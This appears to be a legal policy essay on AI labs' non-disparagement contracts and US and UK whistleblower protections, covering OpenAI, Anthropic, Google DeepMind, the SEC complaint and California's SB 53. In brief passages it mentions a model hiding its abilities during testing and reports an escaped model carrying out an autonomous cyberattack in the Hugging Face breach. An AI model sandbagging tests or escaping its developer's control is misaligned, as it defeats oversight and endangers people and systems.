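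That start date was three days before the open letter and about a week after OpenAI's retreat, so the OpenAI scandal is a more likely cause than the letter.

The difference over equity matters because a person who refused OpenAI's terms stood to lose equity she had already earned, whereas a person who refused Anthropic's would have gone without a new payment. Even the critic knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity. There is also a reasonable argument for paying dismissed employees not to complain publicly about their dismissal, but a clause with that aim could be limited to the dismissal. A general non-disparagement promise would also stop them from saying, years later, that a new safety policy was too weak.

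McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could reveal them. The critic answered that the ones he had seen clearly forbade it. McCandlish then wrote that he was not claiming that Anthropic had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, and that everyone was now free to talk about having signed one. This comes close to conceding that some of the agreements were secret. In an exchange preserved in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, another participant asked whether Anthropic had presented the terms to all departing employees or only some, and how it had chosen them. Those details would help an official work out which former staff had been under restrictions when they gave advice.

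### The Google DeepMind dispute

Google DeepMind put the ban on criticism in the employment contracts of its staff in Britain. The dispute about it began with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned on 20 October 2026. She had joined in May 2023, when Google's published AI principles still ruled out work on weapons and surveillance. Google dropped those commitments in 2025 and signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026. Liguori's contract, as written, barred her from ever criticising these later decisions.

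She had first tried to object internally. By Breese's account, a senior manager refused her request to discuss Google's cloud contract with Israel at a team meeting, and messages she posted about it disappeared if they contained the word "genocide", because Google considered that "aggressive language". She and more than 600 colleagues unsuccessfully petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against the Pentagon deal. Google says it has internal channels for concerns about safety and responsibility. Liguori's experience suggests why some staff would not rely on those channels to object to the company's business, though it doesn't prove that the channels fail for technical safety problems.

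After she spoke publicly, colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November after seeing a contract and interviewing two current employees, who asked not to be named. According to Spider's Web, that contract had no end date. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause, and Spider's Web adds that some of the participants posted emoji alluding to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

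Google assured staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who had left, and told the Post that it had changed its contracts for new employees. Radar Digital and Spider's Web both specify that Google removed the part that extended the ban beyond the end of employment, although the A.V. Club described it as removing the whole agreement from new contracts. New staff apparently still promise not to criticise the company publicly while they work there. Many employers expect this, but the change does not help a current researcher who wants to give evidence at a public hearing.

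The employees want Google to amend the old contracts too. Their request is reasonable, and Google would lose little by agreeing if it truly has no plans to use the clause. Wilkins reported that one of the anonymous employees thought the purpose of an unenforceable clause was "to basically intimidate people". Google may instead have kept the clause out of inertia, since Anthropic had been putting similar terms into agreements by default. Google's motive matters less now that its staff have asked for a correction, because leaving the clause in place is now a deliberate choice. Google has not disclosed how many people the lifetime version binds.

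The clause reportedly bans *public* criticism. If so, a private conversation with an official might not breach it, but evidence that a parliamentary committee publishes probably would, unless the law protected the speaker. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, including those by former staff.

Liguori's case also exposes a gap in the open letter, whose signatories asked companies to permit "risk-related" criticism without defining the term. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) emphasised that she resigned over what Google was already selling, while many other researchers were quitting over the fear that AI might turn against humanity. She told Ette Media that Google was handing over its technology without safeguards and "giving away any monitoring power" (*'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'*, 2026). That sounds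 like a concern about risk, but a company could call it a political objection to a customer, and a former employee would have to guess which view an arbitrator or judge would take.

In the same interview she said that Google's own staff and an outside consultancy had warned the company that the Israeli contract could contribute to human rights violations. Making that claim could break a confidentiality agreement if the facts were not already public, and Google's assurance concerned only the non-disparagement clause.

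### What the labs now promise

| Lab | Where the ban on criticism appeared | What the company has since said | Who may still be bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exit papers, with vested equity at stake | It removed the clause from its standard papers and released most former staff | People with mutual agreements |
| Anthropic | Severance agreements and some non-US employment contracts | It is removing the terms, and signers may say that they signed | People with older agreements, at least on subjects other than safety |
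| Google DeepMind | UK employment contracts | It does not apply the ban to former staff, and new contracts end it on departure | Current staff, and on paper former staff with old contracts |

The entry on safety reflects a later commitment by Anthropic. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, the company promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. This is close to the first principle in the open letter and has the same weakness, because it is unclear whether a former employee would be raising a safety concern by telling a legislator that Anthropic's lobbying is self-serving.

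OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in the same month, covering internal reports and employees' right to make protected disclosures. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stated in its August 2025 risk management framework that employees had whistleblower protections for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Such statements help employees who don't know their rights, but the law already requires companies to respect protected disclosures. Few of the dangers that lab researchers worry about are imminent in the ordinary sense. For example, a model that hides its abilities during testing might do no harm for a year.

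Meta's best-known dispute with a former insider concerns social media. In a memoir, Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy, made allegations about the company's treatment of teenagers, which Meta disputes. She said in a London lecture in November 2026 that she could not discuss her own case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026). She argued that parliaments, the press and the law are outside companies, while "the people who know are on the inside", and asked for AI employees to be freed from contracts that stop them speaking, including those they have already signed.

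## The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

While the open letter's signatories were asking AI companies to change their contracts voluntarily, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers argued that some of the terms were already illegal, and filed complaints with the SEC in June 2024. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed up on 1 July with a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler. The Washington Post (2024) reported the complaint on 13 July, after obtaining the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican.

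The complaint about AI safety went to the SEC, an investment regulator, probably because the agency has a rule against silencing people, Rule 21F-17, and had been fining companies under it for nine years.

### What Rule 21F-17 prohibits

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis. Someone whose original information leads to a successful case can receive 10 to 30 percent of what the SEC collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. The SEC (2011) adopted Rule 21F-17 along with the rest of the programme, because rewarding tips achieves little if employers can forbid them.

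The rule, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to take "any action to impede an individual" from contacting the SEC's staff directly about a suspected breach of securities law. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a communication. The only exception is for certain agreements about lawyers' work for their clients.

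The SEC treats a restrictive clause as a breach even if it never stopped anyone from reporting. The first company it charged over such a clause was KBR, a Houston engineering firm, which made witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss their interviews "without the prior authorization of the Law Department" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2015). KBR could dismiss anyone who broke the promise. The SEC (2015) found no apparent case of KBR preventing a report, but charged it anyway because the clause might deter people from reporting. This makes sense because the people a clause silences do not contact the SEC, so it would rarely be able to find a victim.

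But no court has confirmed this reading. Every company charged under the rule has settled, according to the law firm Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026). A company that contested a charge could argue that the rule's two examples, enforcing an agreement and threatening to enforce one, are actions against a particular person, whereas leaving a clause in a standard form is not. Federal courts have also deferred less to agencies' interpretations since 2024. The argument about standard forms would be harder for OpenAI to make than for most companies, because its release stated that it could recover a departing employee's equity after a breach.

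OpenAI's equity has never traded on an exchange, but the rule applies to any "person", not only to listed companies. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) used it against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska. Monolith let departing employees take part in government investigations but made them waive any "money damages or other individual legal or equitable relief" an agency might award (quoted in the National Law Review). Monolith paid $225,000. *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company*, published by Kohn's own law firm, KKC, noted that 22 people had signed and that no private company outside brokerage and investment advice had faced such a charge before.

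Bishop, in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, questioned whether the SEC's authority could be so wide. That doubt is fair for someone with no connection to investments, but weak for OpenAI. The company had sold equity to investors and run tender offers for its staff, and the laws against securities fraud cover private sales too.

### The four alleged defects

KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four violations that Kohn said were in the contracts. In the letter, he cited earlier SEC cases for each violation.

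| Alleged defect at OpenAI | Earlier case | Clause at fault | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement clauses did not exempt reports to the SEC | Brink's, 2022 | A confidentiality duty backed by $75,000 in fixed damages, plus legal fees | $400,000 |
| Staff needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities | KBR, 2015 | Witnesses needed the legal department's approval to discuss an internal investigation | $130,000 |
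| Staff had to keep the agreements secret | J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 | Clients had to keep their settlements, and the facts behind them, confidential | $18 million |
| Staff waived whistleblower awards | BlueLinx, 2016 | Departing employees gave up any money from a complaint to a federal agency | $265,000 |

The Brink's case only loosely matches the non-disparagement allegation, since the security company's clause covered confidential information rather than criticism. But the SEC's reasoning still applies. According to a case record at NYU Law, the SEC found that employees had to choose between identifying themselves to the company as whistleblowers and risking the $75,000 in damages. Brink's had added the damages clause shortly after the KBR settlement, so that earlier case did little to deter it. The SEC also found that from January 2017 executives' severance agreements explained their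 right to report, while ordinary staff's agreements kept the restrictive wording until April 2019.

OpenAI could have answered that its exit release contained exceptions, including one for giving information to an agency's "claim, hearing or investigation". The J.P. Morgan case shows why that might not be enough. The SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) describes how, from 2020 to 2023, the bank regularly asked retail clients to sign a confidential release if it had paid them more than $1,000 over a complaint. The release let clients respond to the SEC's inquiries but "prohibited clients from affirmatively reporting", according to a finding quoted in Debevoise's *SEC Brings Whistleblower Action Over Retail Client Agreements* (2024). OpenAI's exception is similarly ambiguous, because a first tip may prompt an investigation rather than contribute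 to one.

The consent allegation is harder to check against the leaked papers. The exit release required departing employees to notify OpenAI if an agency ordered them to speak, which is not the same as asking for its consent. Kohn gave the SEC other agreements as exhibits, and the consent requirement may be in those. But even a duty to notify can be a violation. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) reported that Activision Blizzard, a video game company, had required departing employees to tell it if a regulator contacted them, and agreed to pay $35 million in 2023. The settlement also covered failures in how Activision handled workplace complaints.

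The secrecy allegation depends on the others. Kohn argued that OpenAI could not keep its agreements confidential because the agreements contained securities violations. If the SEC found nothing wrong with the other clauses, the secrecy clause would not be concealing a violation.

Kohn's complaint about whistleblower awards had the most precedent, because the SEC had penalised several companies for making people waive them. In the leaked release, however, signers gave up further money from OpenAI for taking part in an investigation, whereas whistleblower awards come from the SEC. If another OpenAI contract waived SEC awards outright, as Kohn alleged, the company would have little defence.

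Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, added that the agreements might violate federal laws against obstruction of justice. This is his least persuasive claim. The statute he relied on punishes people who knowingly retaliate against someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a crime, and he did not publicly identify anyone OpenAI had punished for doing so. He was acting as an advocate, and the exhibits that would test his other allegations remain confidential.

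### OpenAI's answer and Grassley's questions

Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that OpenAI had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The removal dealt with one of the four alleged defects. She did not mention the other three, which concerned consent, secrecy and awards.

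A company can also be fined over its employee agreements even if its policy lets staff talk to regulators. The investment firm D. E. Shaw told its staff in 2017 that they could do so, but took longer to correct the agreements they had signed. In 2023 the SEC fined it $10 million because those agreements barred employees from disclosing confidential information, with no exception for whistleblowers. Legal Dive cited the case in its coverage of the OpenAI complaint.

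Grassley wrote to Sam Altman on 1 August 2024, after his staff had twice spoken to OpenAI's and requested records. Grassley (2024) wanted answers to three questions by 15 August:

1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
2. How many employees had asked OpenAI since 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, what did they want to disclose, and did the company let them?
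3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, on what basis and with what outcome?

The second question was clever because, if OpenAI did require consent, it should have had a record of people asking for it. Grassley could have learned from a long list of requests what employees thought the government should know. An empty list would have been harder to interpret, because employees might have had nothing to report or might have been afraid to ask.

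Wong's statement had already partly answered Grassley's first question but provided no documents. Grassley could not compel OpenAI to supply the rest because he was the senior Republican on a committee that Democrats then controlled. Five other senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, had also asked Altman about employee agreements in July, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Grassley later introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

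### What the SEC has done

Kohn told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the agency would not confirm that the complaint existed. No outcome appears to be public as of December 2026. The SEC investigates in private and often closes cases without an announcement, so it may have dropped the matter or still be investigating. It generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it would have until 2029 to act on agreements signed in the spring of 2024.

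The agency has also become less active under its current chair, Paul Atkins. In May 2026 it fined Foot Locker, a shoe retailer, $148,000 for making departing employees waive whistleblower awards. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) reports that this was the first settlement under the rule since January 2025, so there was none with OpenAI between those dates. Debevoise thinks the current commission may be less active and will pursue clauses its staff consider clearly illegal. One case in sixteen months fits that view better than Troutman's, which is that the case is evidence of continuity with Gensler's SEC.

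Foot Locker's case suggests that OpenAI's changes in May 2024 would not protect it from a fine. Foot Locker had begun dropping its clause before SEC staff contacted it, and had never enforced the clause. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the SEC acted even without apparent fraud or harm to investors.

Any fine would probably be trivial for OpenAI. Kohn asked the SEC to punish the company for each improper agreement, and Foot Locker's penalty works out to exactly $1,000 for each of 148 agreements. At that rate, OpenAI would be fined $500,000 if 500 people had signed its agreements, which is roughly the number of former staff who might have done so by mid-2024. Monolith's rate, about $10,000 per person, would bring the fine to $5 million. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by June 2026, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026).

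Kohn's request that OpenAI notify all past and current employees of their right to report could do more good. KBR agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact people who had signed its statement, and Monolith had told its former employees that their agreements did not limit awards. OpenAI's emails of May 2024 mainly concerned criticism of the company, so a former employee who read one might still not have known whether she could send the SEC a confidential document.

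### When a safety warning concerns investors

The rule protects reports about possible violations of securities law, and releasing a dangerous product does not in itself violate that law. Suppose a researcher knows that her company released a model that had failed a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the company had told investors that it never releases a model that fails this test, it may have deceived them about something they would consider important. She could report that without being certain, because the rule covers "possible" violations. She would have a much weaker case if the company had made no such promise and had warned investors that its safeguards might fail. Even then, a company can mislead investors if it describes something as a future risk when it has already happened.

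A former employee who complains to the SEC may have to present a danger to the public as a deception of shareholders. The people who read her report will mostly be experts in company disclosure, who may not be able to tell whether a test was sound. The most serious risks can also be awkward to describe this way, because a company may have warned investors about a catastrophe in general terms, which makes it harder to argue that it misled them.

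How much a company must tell investors therefore affects how much its staff can report. In an opinion piece for Fortune (2026), a member of EyesOnOpenAI urged the SEC to make OpenAI disclose the risks in its governance before it sells shares to the public. EyesOnOpenAI is a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. The writer objected that the SEC was proposing to require less disclosure from the most highly valued companies. If the SEC does so, those companies will make fewer statements that an insider could show to be false.

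Rule 21F-17 also protects contact only with the SEC. In its settlement, Brink's agreed to tell employees that they could give information to any government agency without notifying the company. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce objected that the SEC "plainly lacks statutory authority" to require such a broad statement (Peirce (2022)). She seems right about the rule's text, which mentions no other agency. Companies can still agree to broader wording to settle a case, as KBR also did. But a former OpenAI employee who wants to brief a legislator or the UK's AI Security Institute cannot rely on this rule.

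### Protection against retaliation

Only the SEC enforces Rule 21F-17. A different part of the Dodd-Frank Act lets whistleblowers sue employers who punish them for reporting, but the Supreme Court interpreted that part narrowly in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, said the company fired him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers. He had not told the SEC. All nine justices agreed that he could not sue under Dodd-Frank, because Congress had defined a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC.

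The decision is awkward for AI labs because their staff usually raise a problem with colleagues first. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach would have gained Dodd-Frank protection only if, before any retaliation, they had also written to the SEC about a suspected violation of securities law. Congress's rule therefore rewards people for going to the government before giving their employer a chance to fix the problem.

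The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, fills part of the gap, but mainly at publicly traded companies.

| | Dodd-Frank | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Public and private companies | Public companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and some contractors |
| Who must receive the report | The SEC, in writing | A supervisor, a federal agency, or a member or committee of Congress |
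| Subject | Violations of securities law | Securities, wire, mail or bank fraud, shareholder fraud, or a breach of SEC rules |
| Time to bring a claim | Usually six years | 180 days |
| Lost pay | Double | The amount lost, with interest |
| Arbitration | Appeals courts have allowed it | A contract cannot require it in advance |

A report to a senator counts under Sarbanes-Oxley, which is the most useful difference for a former employee who wants to advise Congress. The report must still concern fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules, but wire fraud can include lying to a customer. If a lab lied about its safety tests to win a government contract, an employee who reported it might be protected even if no investor had lost money, though some courts have required a connection to shareholders. The protection for someone who has already left is less clear, because the law forbids discrimination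 in the "terms and conditions of employment", and a threat to sue a former employee may not qualify.

Several labs have gone public or may soon do so. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed publicly to sell shares, and it began trading on 19 November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Sarbanes-Oxley now protects its staff, including when they report to their own managers. SpaceX, which had pitched itself to investors as an AI-focused space company, listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has long been public. However, US courts have held that this protection does not cover people employed abroad, so DeepMind's London staff probably cannot use it.

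OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially to list its shares. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Altman called that September an "ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected it to be ready in 2027. A confidential filing does not bring a company under Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower section, so OpenAI's employees will not have its protection until the company lists. Listing would also weaken OpenAI's control over former staff's equity, because those with freely tradable shares could sell them without being invited to a tender offer.

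## US laws that protect disclosures to government

Securities law protects a former employee only if the safety problem she reports also involves fraud or a breach of SEC rules. No general federal law protects reports of other safety problems. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", meaning serious and identifiable harm even if nobody has broken a law, but Sayidali and colleagues note that it applies only to government employees. Former AI lab staff must rely on two narrower federal provisions and on the law of the state where they worked, usually California.

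### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

In 2016 Congress gave companies a federal right to sue over stolen trade secrets and added an exception for whistleblowers (18 U.S.C. 1833(b), published by GovInfo). A person is not civilly or criminally liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if the disclosure is made "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

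The exception protects any "individual", so a former employee has the same immunity as a current one. Before 2016, the law exempted only reports to a government body with authority over the violation, but it now covers reports to any federal, state or local official in the US. It doesn't cover reports to the UK's AI Security Institute, because its staff are not US officials.

The word "solely" narrows the immunity considerably. It protects a researcher who describes a secret safeguard to show that her company lied about it, but not one who describes the same safeguard to help officials understand where the technology is heading, even if they find it useful. The immunity also does not excuse unlawful access to the material.

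A bigger problem is that the immunity applies to trade secret law and does not mention contracts. A lab could sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement instead of theft of a trade secret. A court might well reject that claim, since Congress presumably did not mean to permit a disclosure and still let the company punish it as a breach of contract. But the former employee would be relying on a judge's or arbitrator's view of public policy. Oddly, the text of the immunity also does not cover confidential information that is too trivial to be a trade secret.

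Employers must mention the immunity, or refer to a policy that does, in any agreement with an employee or contractor that covers confidential information. Leaving it out does not void the agreement, but the employer cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees if it sues that person under the federal trade secret law.

A person who qualifies for the immunity may still have to go through part of a lawsuit to prove it. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because it did not yet have facts about what he planned to do with the documents.

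### The federal crime of retaliation

Stephen Kohn's complaint about OpenAI relied partly on 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), which makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. The law covers "any action harmful to any person, including interference with the lawful employment or livelihood" (Justia, *2023 U.S. Code*, 2023), and the maximum sentence is ten years.

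This law clearly protects former staff, and a threat to their equity could count as interference with their livelihood. It also covers disclosures about any federal offence. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about a safety test can be such an offence, though skipping the test generally is not.

This law is still of limited use to a person deciding whether to speak. It leaves her contract in force, and only a prosecutor can bring a case under it. The prosecutor must prove that the company intended to retaliate, as the Justice Department explains in an archived manual, and a company that sues a former employee can say it only wanted to protect its secrets. The officer who receives the report must also be acting for the federal government, so a report to a state attorney general does not count.

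Protection for testimony to Congress is less clear. The Justice Department's *Scope Of 18 U.S.C. 1513* describes the section as covering retaliation for taking part in legislative proceedings. But the section's witness provisions cover physical injury, property damage and threats of either. The paragraph on interference with a person's livelihood, which Congress added in 2002, mentions only information given to law enforcement officers.

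### California's general whistleblower law

California Labor Code section 1102.5 bars employers in every industry from retaliating against an employee for disclosing what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, lists the permitted recipients as a government or law enforcement agency, certain people inside the company, and any public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. A legislative committee holding a hearing should fit the last description, but an aide who wants to informally discuss a draft bill probably doesn't.

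If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can sue for damages, and the state can fine the company up to $10,000 per violation.

The law does not protect a warning about something dangerous but legal. LawAI also criticises it for leaving out contractors, whom labs often hire to attack models in search of weaknesses. Its protection of former employees is uncertain. Someone whom a lab dismissed for reporting can clearly sue, but the law was not written for someone who first speaks to an official a year after resigning, when she has no job to lose.

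Another California statute, the Silenced No More Act, may help her more. Since 2022 it has prohibited terms in separation agreements that stop people from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace", which include any conduct the employee reasonably believes is unlawful. Such terms are unenforceable, whoever the employee tells. But the legislature was mainly concerned with harassment and discrimination, and a company could argue that a skipped model test is not that sort of act.

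### SB 53 and catastrophic risk

SB 53, California's 2025 law on safety frameworks and incident reports, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as above the revenue threshold. The list is probably longer now, since labs have released much more capable models.

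California's SB 53 helps whistleblowers most through the duties it places on large developers, which must follow their own published frameworks and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that skips a test promised in its framework breaks state law, and Labor Code section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the breach to a government agency.

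SB 53 separately protects some warnings about danger where nobody has broken the law. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and must result from a catastrophic risk. Under the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, that means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do it in one of the following ways:

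- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* excludes lost equity value, so a fall in the company's share price does not count towards the billion-dollar threshold. A cyberattack that a human directs does not count either, however large. LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths seems not to be enough, and that hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not be enough either.

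A high threshold keeps the attorney general from sorting through reports of ordinary product faults, and the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. But she has to estimate casualties from an event that has never happened, and risk her career on a court finding that estimate reasonable.

Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. The breach was an autonomous cyberattack by an escaped model, which is the sort of event SB 53 describes. But to claim protection for a warning about danger alone, the employees would have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. A warning that a model might break into another company's servers may not meet that threshold. They would have had an easier case if the poor monitoring broke a promise in OpenAI's published framework.

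The protection for reporting dangers applies only to a "covered employee", defined as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include physical harm from a model that has escaped control, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to injury or loss. A critique published by Tech Policy Press called the definition quite narrow. LawAI thinks it might cover anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her own job is the most likely to be left unprotected.

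SB 53 deals with contracts more directly than the other laws do. According to the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Because the ban covers enforcement, it should also apply to agreements signed before the law took effect in January 2026. A second ban covers contracts that prevent disclosures under section 1102.5, but it prohibits only entering into them, so it may not apply to older agreements.

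The Act does not mention former employees. A former employee can argue that she was a covered employee when she signed, and that the company could not lawfully include the term. The argument is good for a new contract but weaker for an old one that the company tries to enforce after she has left.

The remedies for retaliation go beyond the $10,000 fine. A successful plaintiff can recover legal fees, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to issue that order, and an appeal does not suspend it.

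Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Employees may use the channel in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. LawAI warns that an employee could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if the company discovered who she was. A report to the attorney general may lead nowhere, because LawAI finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to act on a danger when nobody has broken the law.

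### New York

New York Labor Law section 740 is the broadest of these laws. Since amendments in 2022, it has expressly covered former employees and independent contractors. It protects reports of a suspected violation of law or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which LawAI notes can include significant harm to a single person.

The list of recipients is also broad, covering supervisors, regulators, law enforcement agencies, Congress, state legislatures, and individual legislators and their employees. A former researcher could therefore warn a legislator's aide. She must usually make a good-faith effort to notify the employer first, but not if, for example, she reasonably fears that the company would destroy evidence.

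A person who suffers retaliation has two years to sue, and can seek lost pay, legal fees and, for wilful violations, punitive damages. But the section does not expressly void a conflicting contract. Its definition of retaliation covers threats to a former employee's current or future employment more clearly than it covers a lawsuit over an NDA. The law is also of little use to most lab staff because they work in California, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in New York.

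| Law | Former staff | Subjects | Recipients in government | Effect on the contract | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Yes | Suspected violations of law | Any federal, state or local official | None stated | Defence against trade secret claims |
| 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) | Yes | Possible federal offences | Federal law enforcement officers | None | Prosecution, up to ten years in prison |
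| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Unclear for reports after leaving | Suspected violations of law | Agencies, and public bodies holding an inquiry | SB 53 bans frontier developers from signing conflicting terms | Damages and a fine of up to $10,000 |
| California SB 53 | Not mentioned | Catastrophic risk, or breaches of the state's frontier AI law | State attorney general and federal authorities | Bans conflicting terms and their enforcement | Damages, court orders and legal fees |
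| New York Labor Law 740 | Yes | Violations of law, or substantial and specific danger | Agencies, police, courts and legislators, including their staff | None stated | Damages, lost pay and legal fees |

### Subpoenas and voluntary briefings

A private contract cannot cancel a legal duty to give evidence, so if a congressional committee subpoenas a former researcher, she cannot refuse to comply just because she signed an NDA. Refusing without a legal excuse is contempt of Congress, a crime that carries up to a year in prison. She can still object that a question falls outside the committee's inquiry, or ask to discuss a trade secret in a closed session.

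Agencies can issue subpoenas too, but most must ask a court to enforce them, where the recipient can contest the demand. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity, and that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was investigating safety at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both offices can generally demand evidence from companies and individuals, including former employees.

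A subpoena compels answers only to the questions the official asks. If a committee asks how a lab monitored its models and the witness volunteers a training method, her contract still applies to that part of her answer. OpenAI's old release contained the same limit. An official therefore needs to know roughly what to ask before a subpoena can help, and may need an informal conversation first.

A witness who testifies under subpoena may still face legal action from the company. In November 1995 Jeffrey Wigand, the former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, gave evidence in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry, although a Kentucky judge had ordered him to keep the company's secrets. Brown & Williamson was suing him for breaking his confidentiality agreement. It dropped the case in 1997 as part of a wider settlement.

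If a former employee gives a voluntary briefing, her contract applies in full unless a particular law protects what she says. This is true even if she is answering an official letter. In August 2026, members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic asking for their logs of security incidents, and both companies declined, according to the office of Representative Greg Casar of Texas. The Next Web reported that only one request at the time had a committee's backing, and that request was only for a briefing. A company can legally ignore such a letter, and if it sues a former employee who answers one, she cannot argue that the law required her to answer.

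Under California Civil Code section 1670.11, a contract cannot waive a person's right to testify about the other party's alleged criminal conduct or sexual harassment when a legislature or agency has asked her to in writing. On those subjects, a written request has much the same effect on the contract as a subpoena, and an official can easily send one.

Courts have sometimes also protected voluntary conversations. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld an order barring a drug company from enforcing settlement terms against staff who wanted to help the federal agency that investigates job discrimination. The judges thought the public interest in the investigation outweighed the company's interest in its settlements. A former lab employee talking to Bonta's investigators could make the same argument. The argument would be much weaker for someone advising an official who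 was not conducting an investigation.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Protection under all these laws depends on who receives the information, which is why there was so much argument when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the end of September 2026. The company reportedly suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety group. It told the Wall Street Journal that they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information".

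Casar called the dismissals outrageous and wrote that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that California law generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government or to someone inside the company, but that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations. He thought there probably shouldn't be one, but withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had treated the three fairly.

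Bullock seems right about the law. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 do not list private research groups as recipients. However, the federal trade secret immunity covers disclosures that reach an official "indirectly", so someone who used a safety group to pass a report to the government might have an argument for immunity. Nobody has suggested that the three were doing that. If one of them had sent the same document to Bonta, with reasonable cause to believe that it revealed a violation, OpenAI could not lawfully have fired her for sending it.

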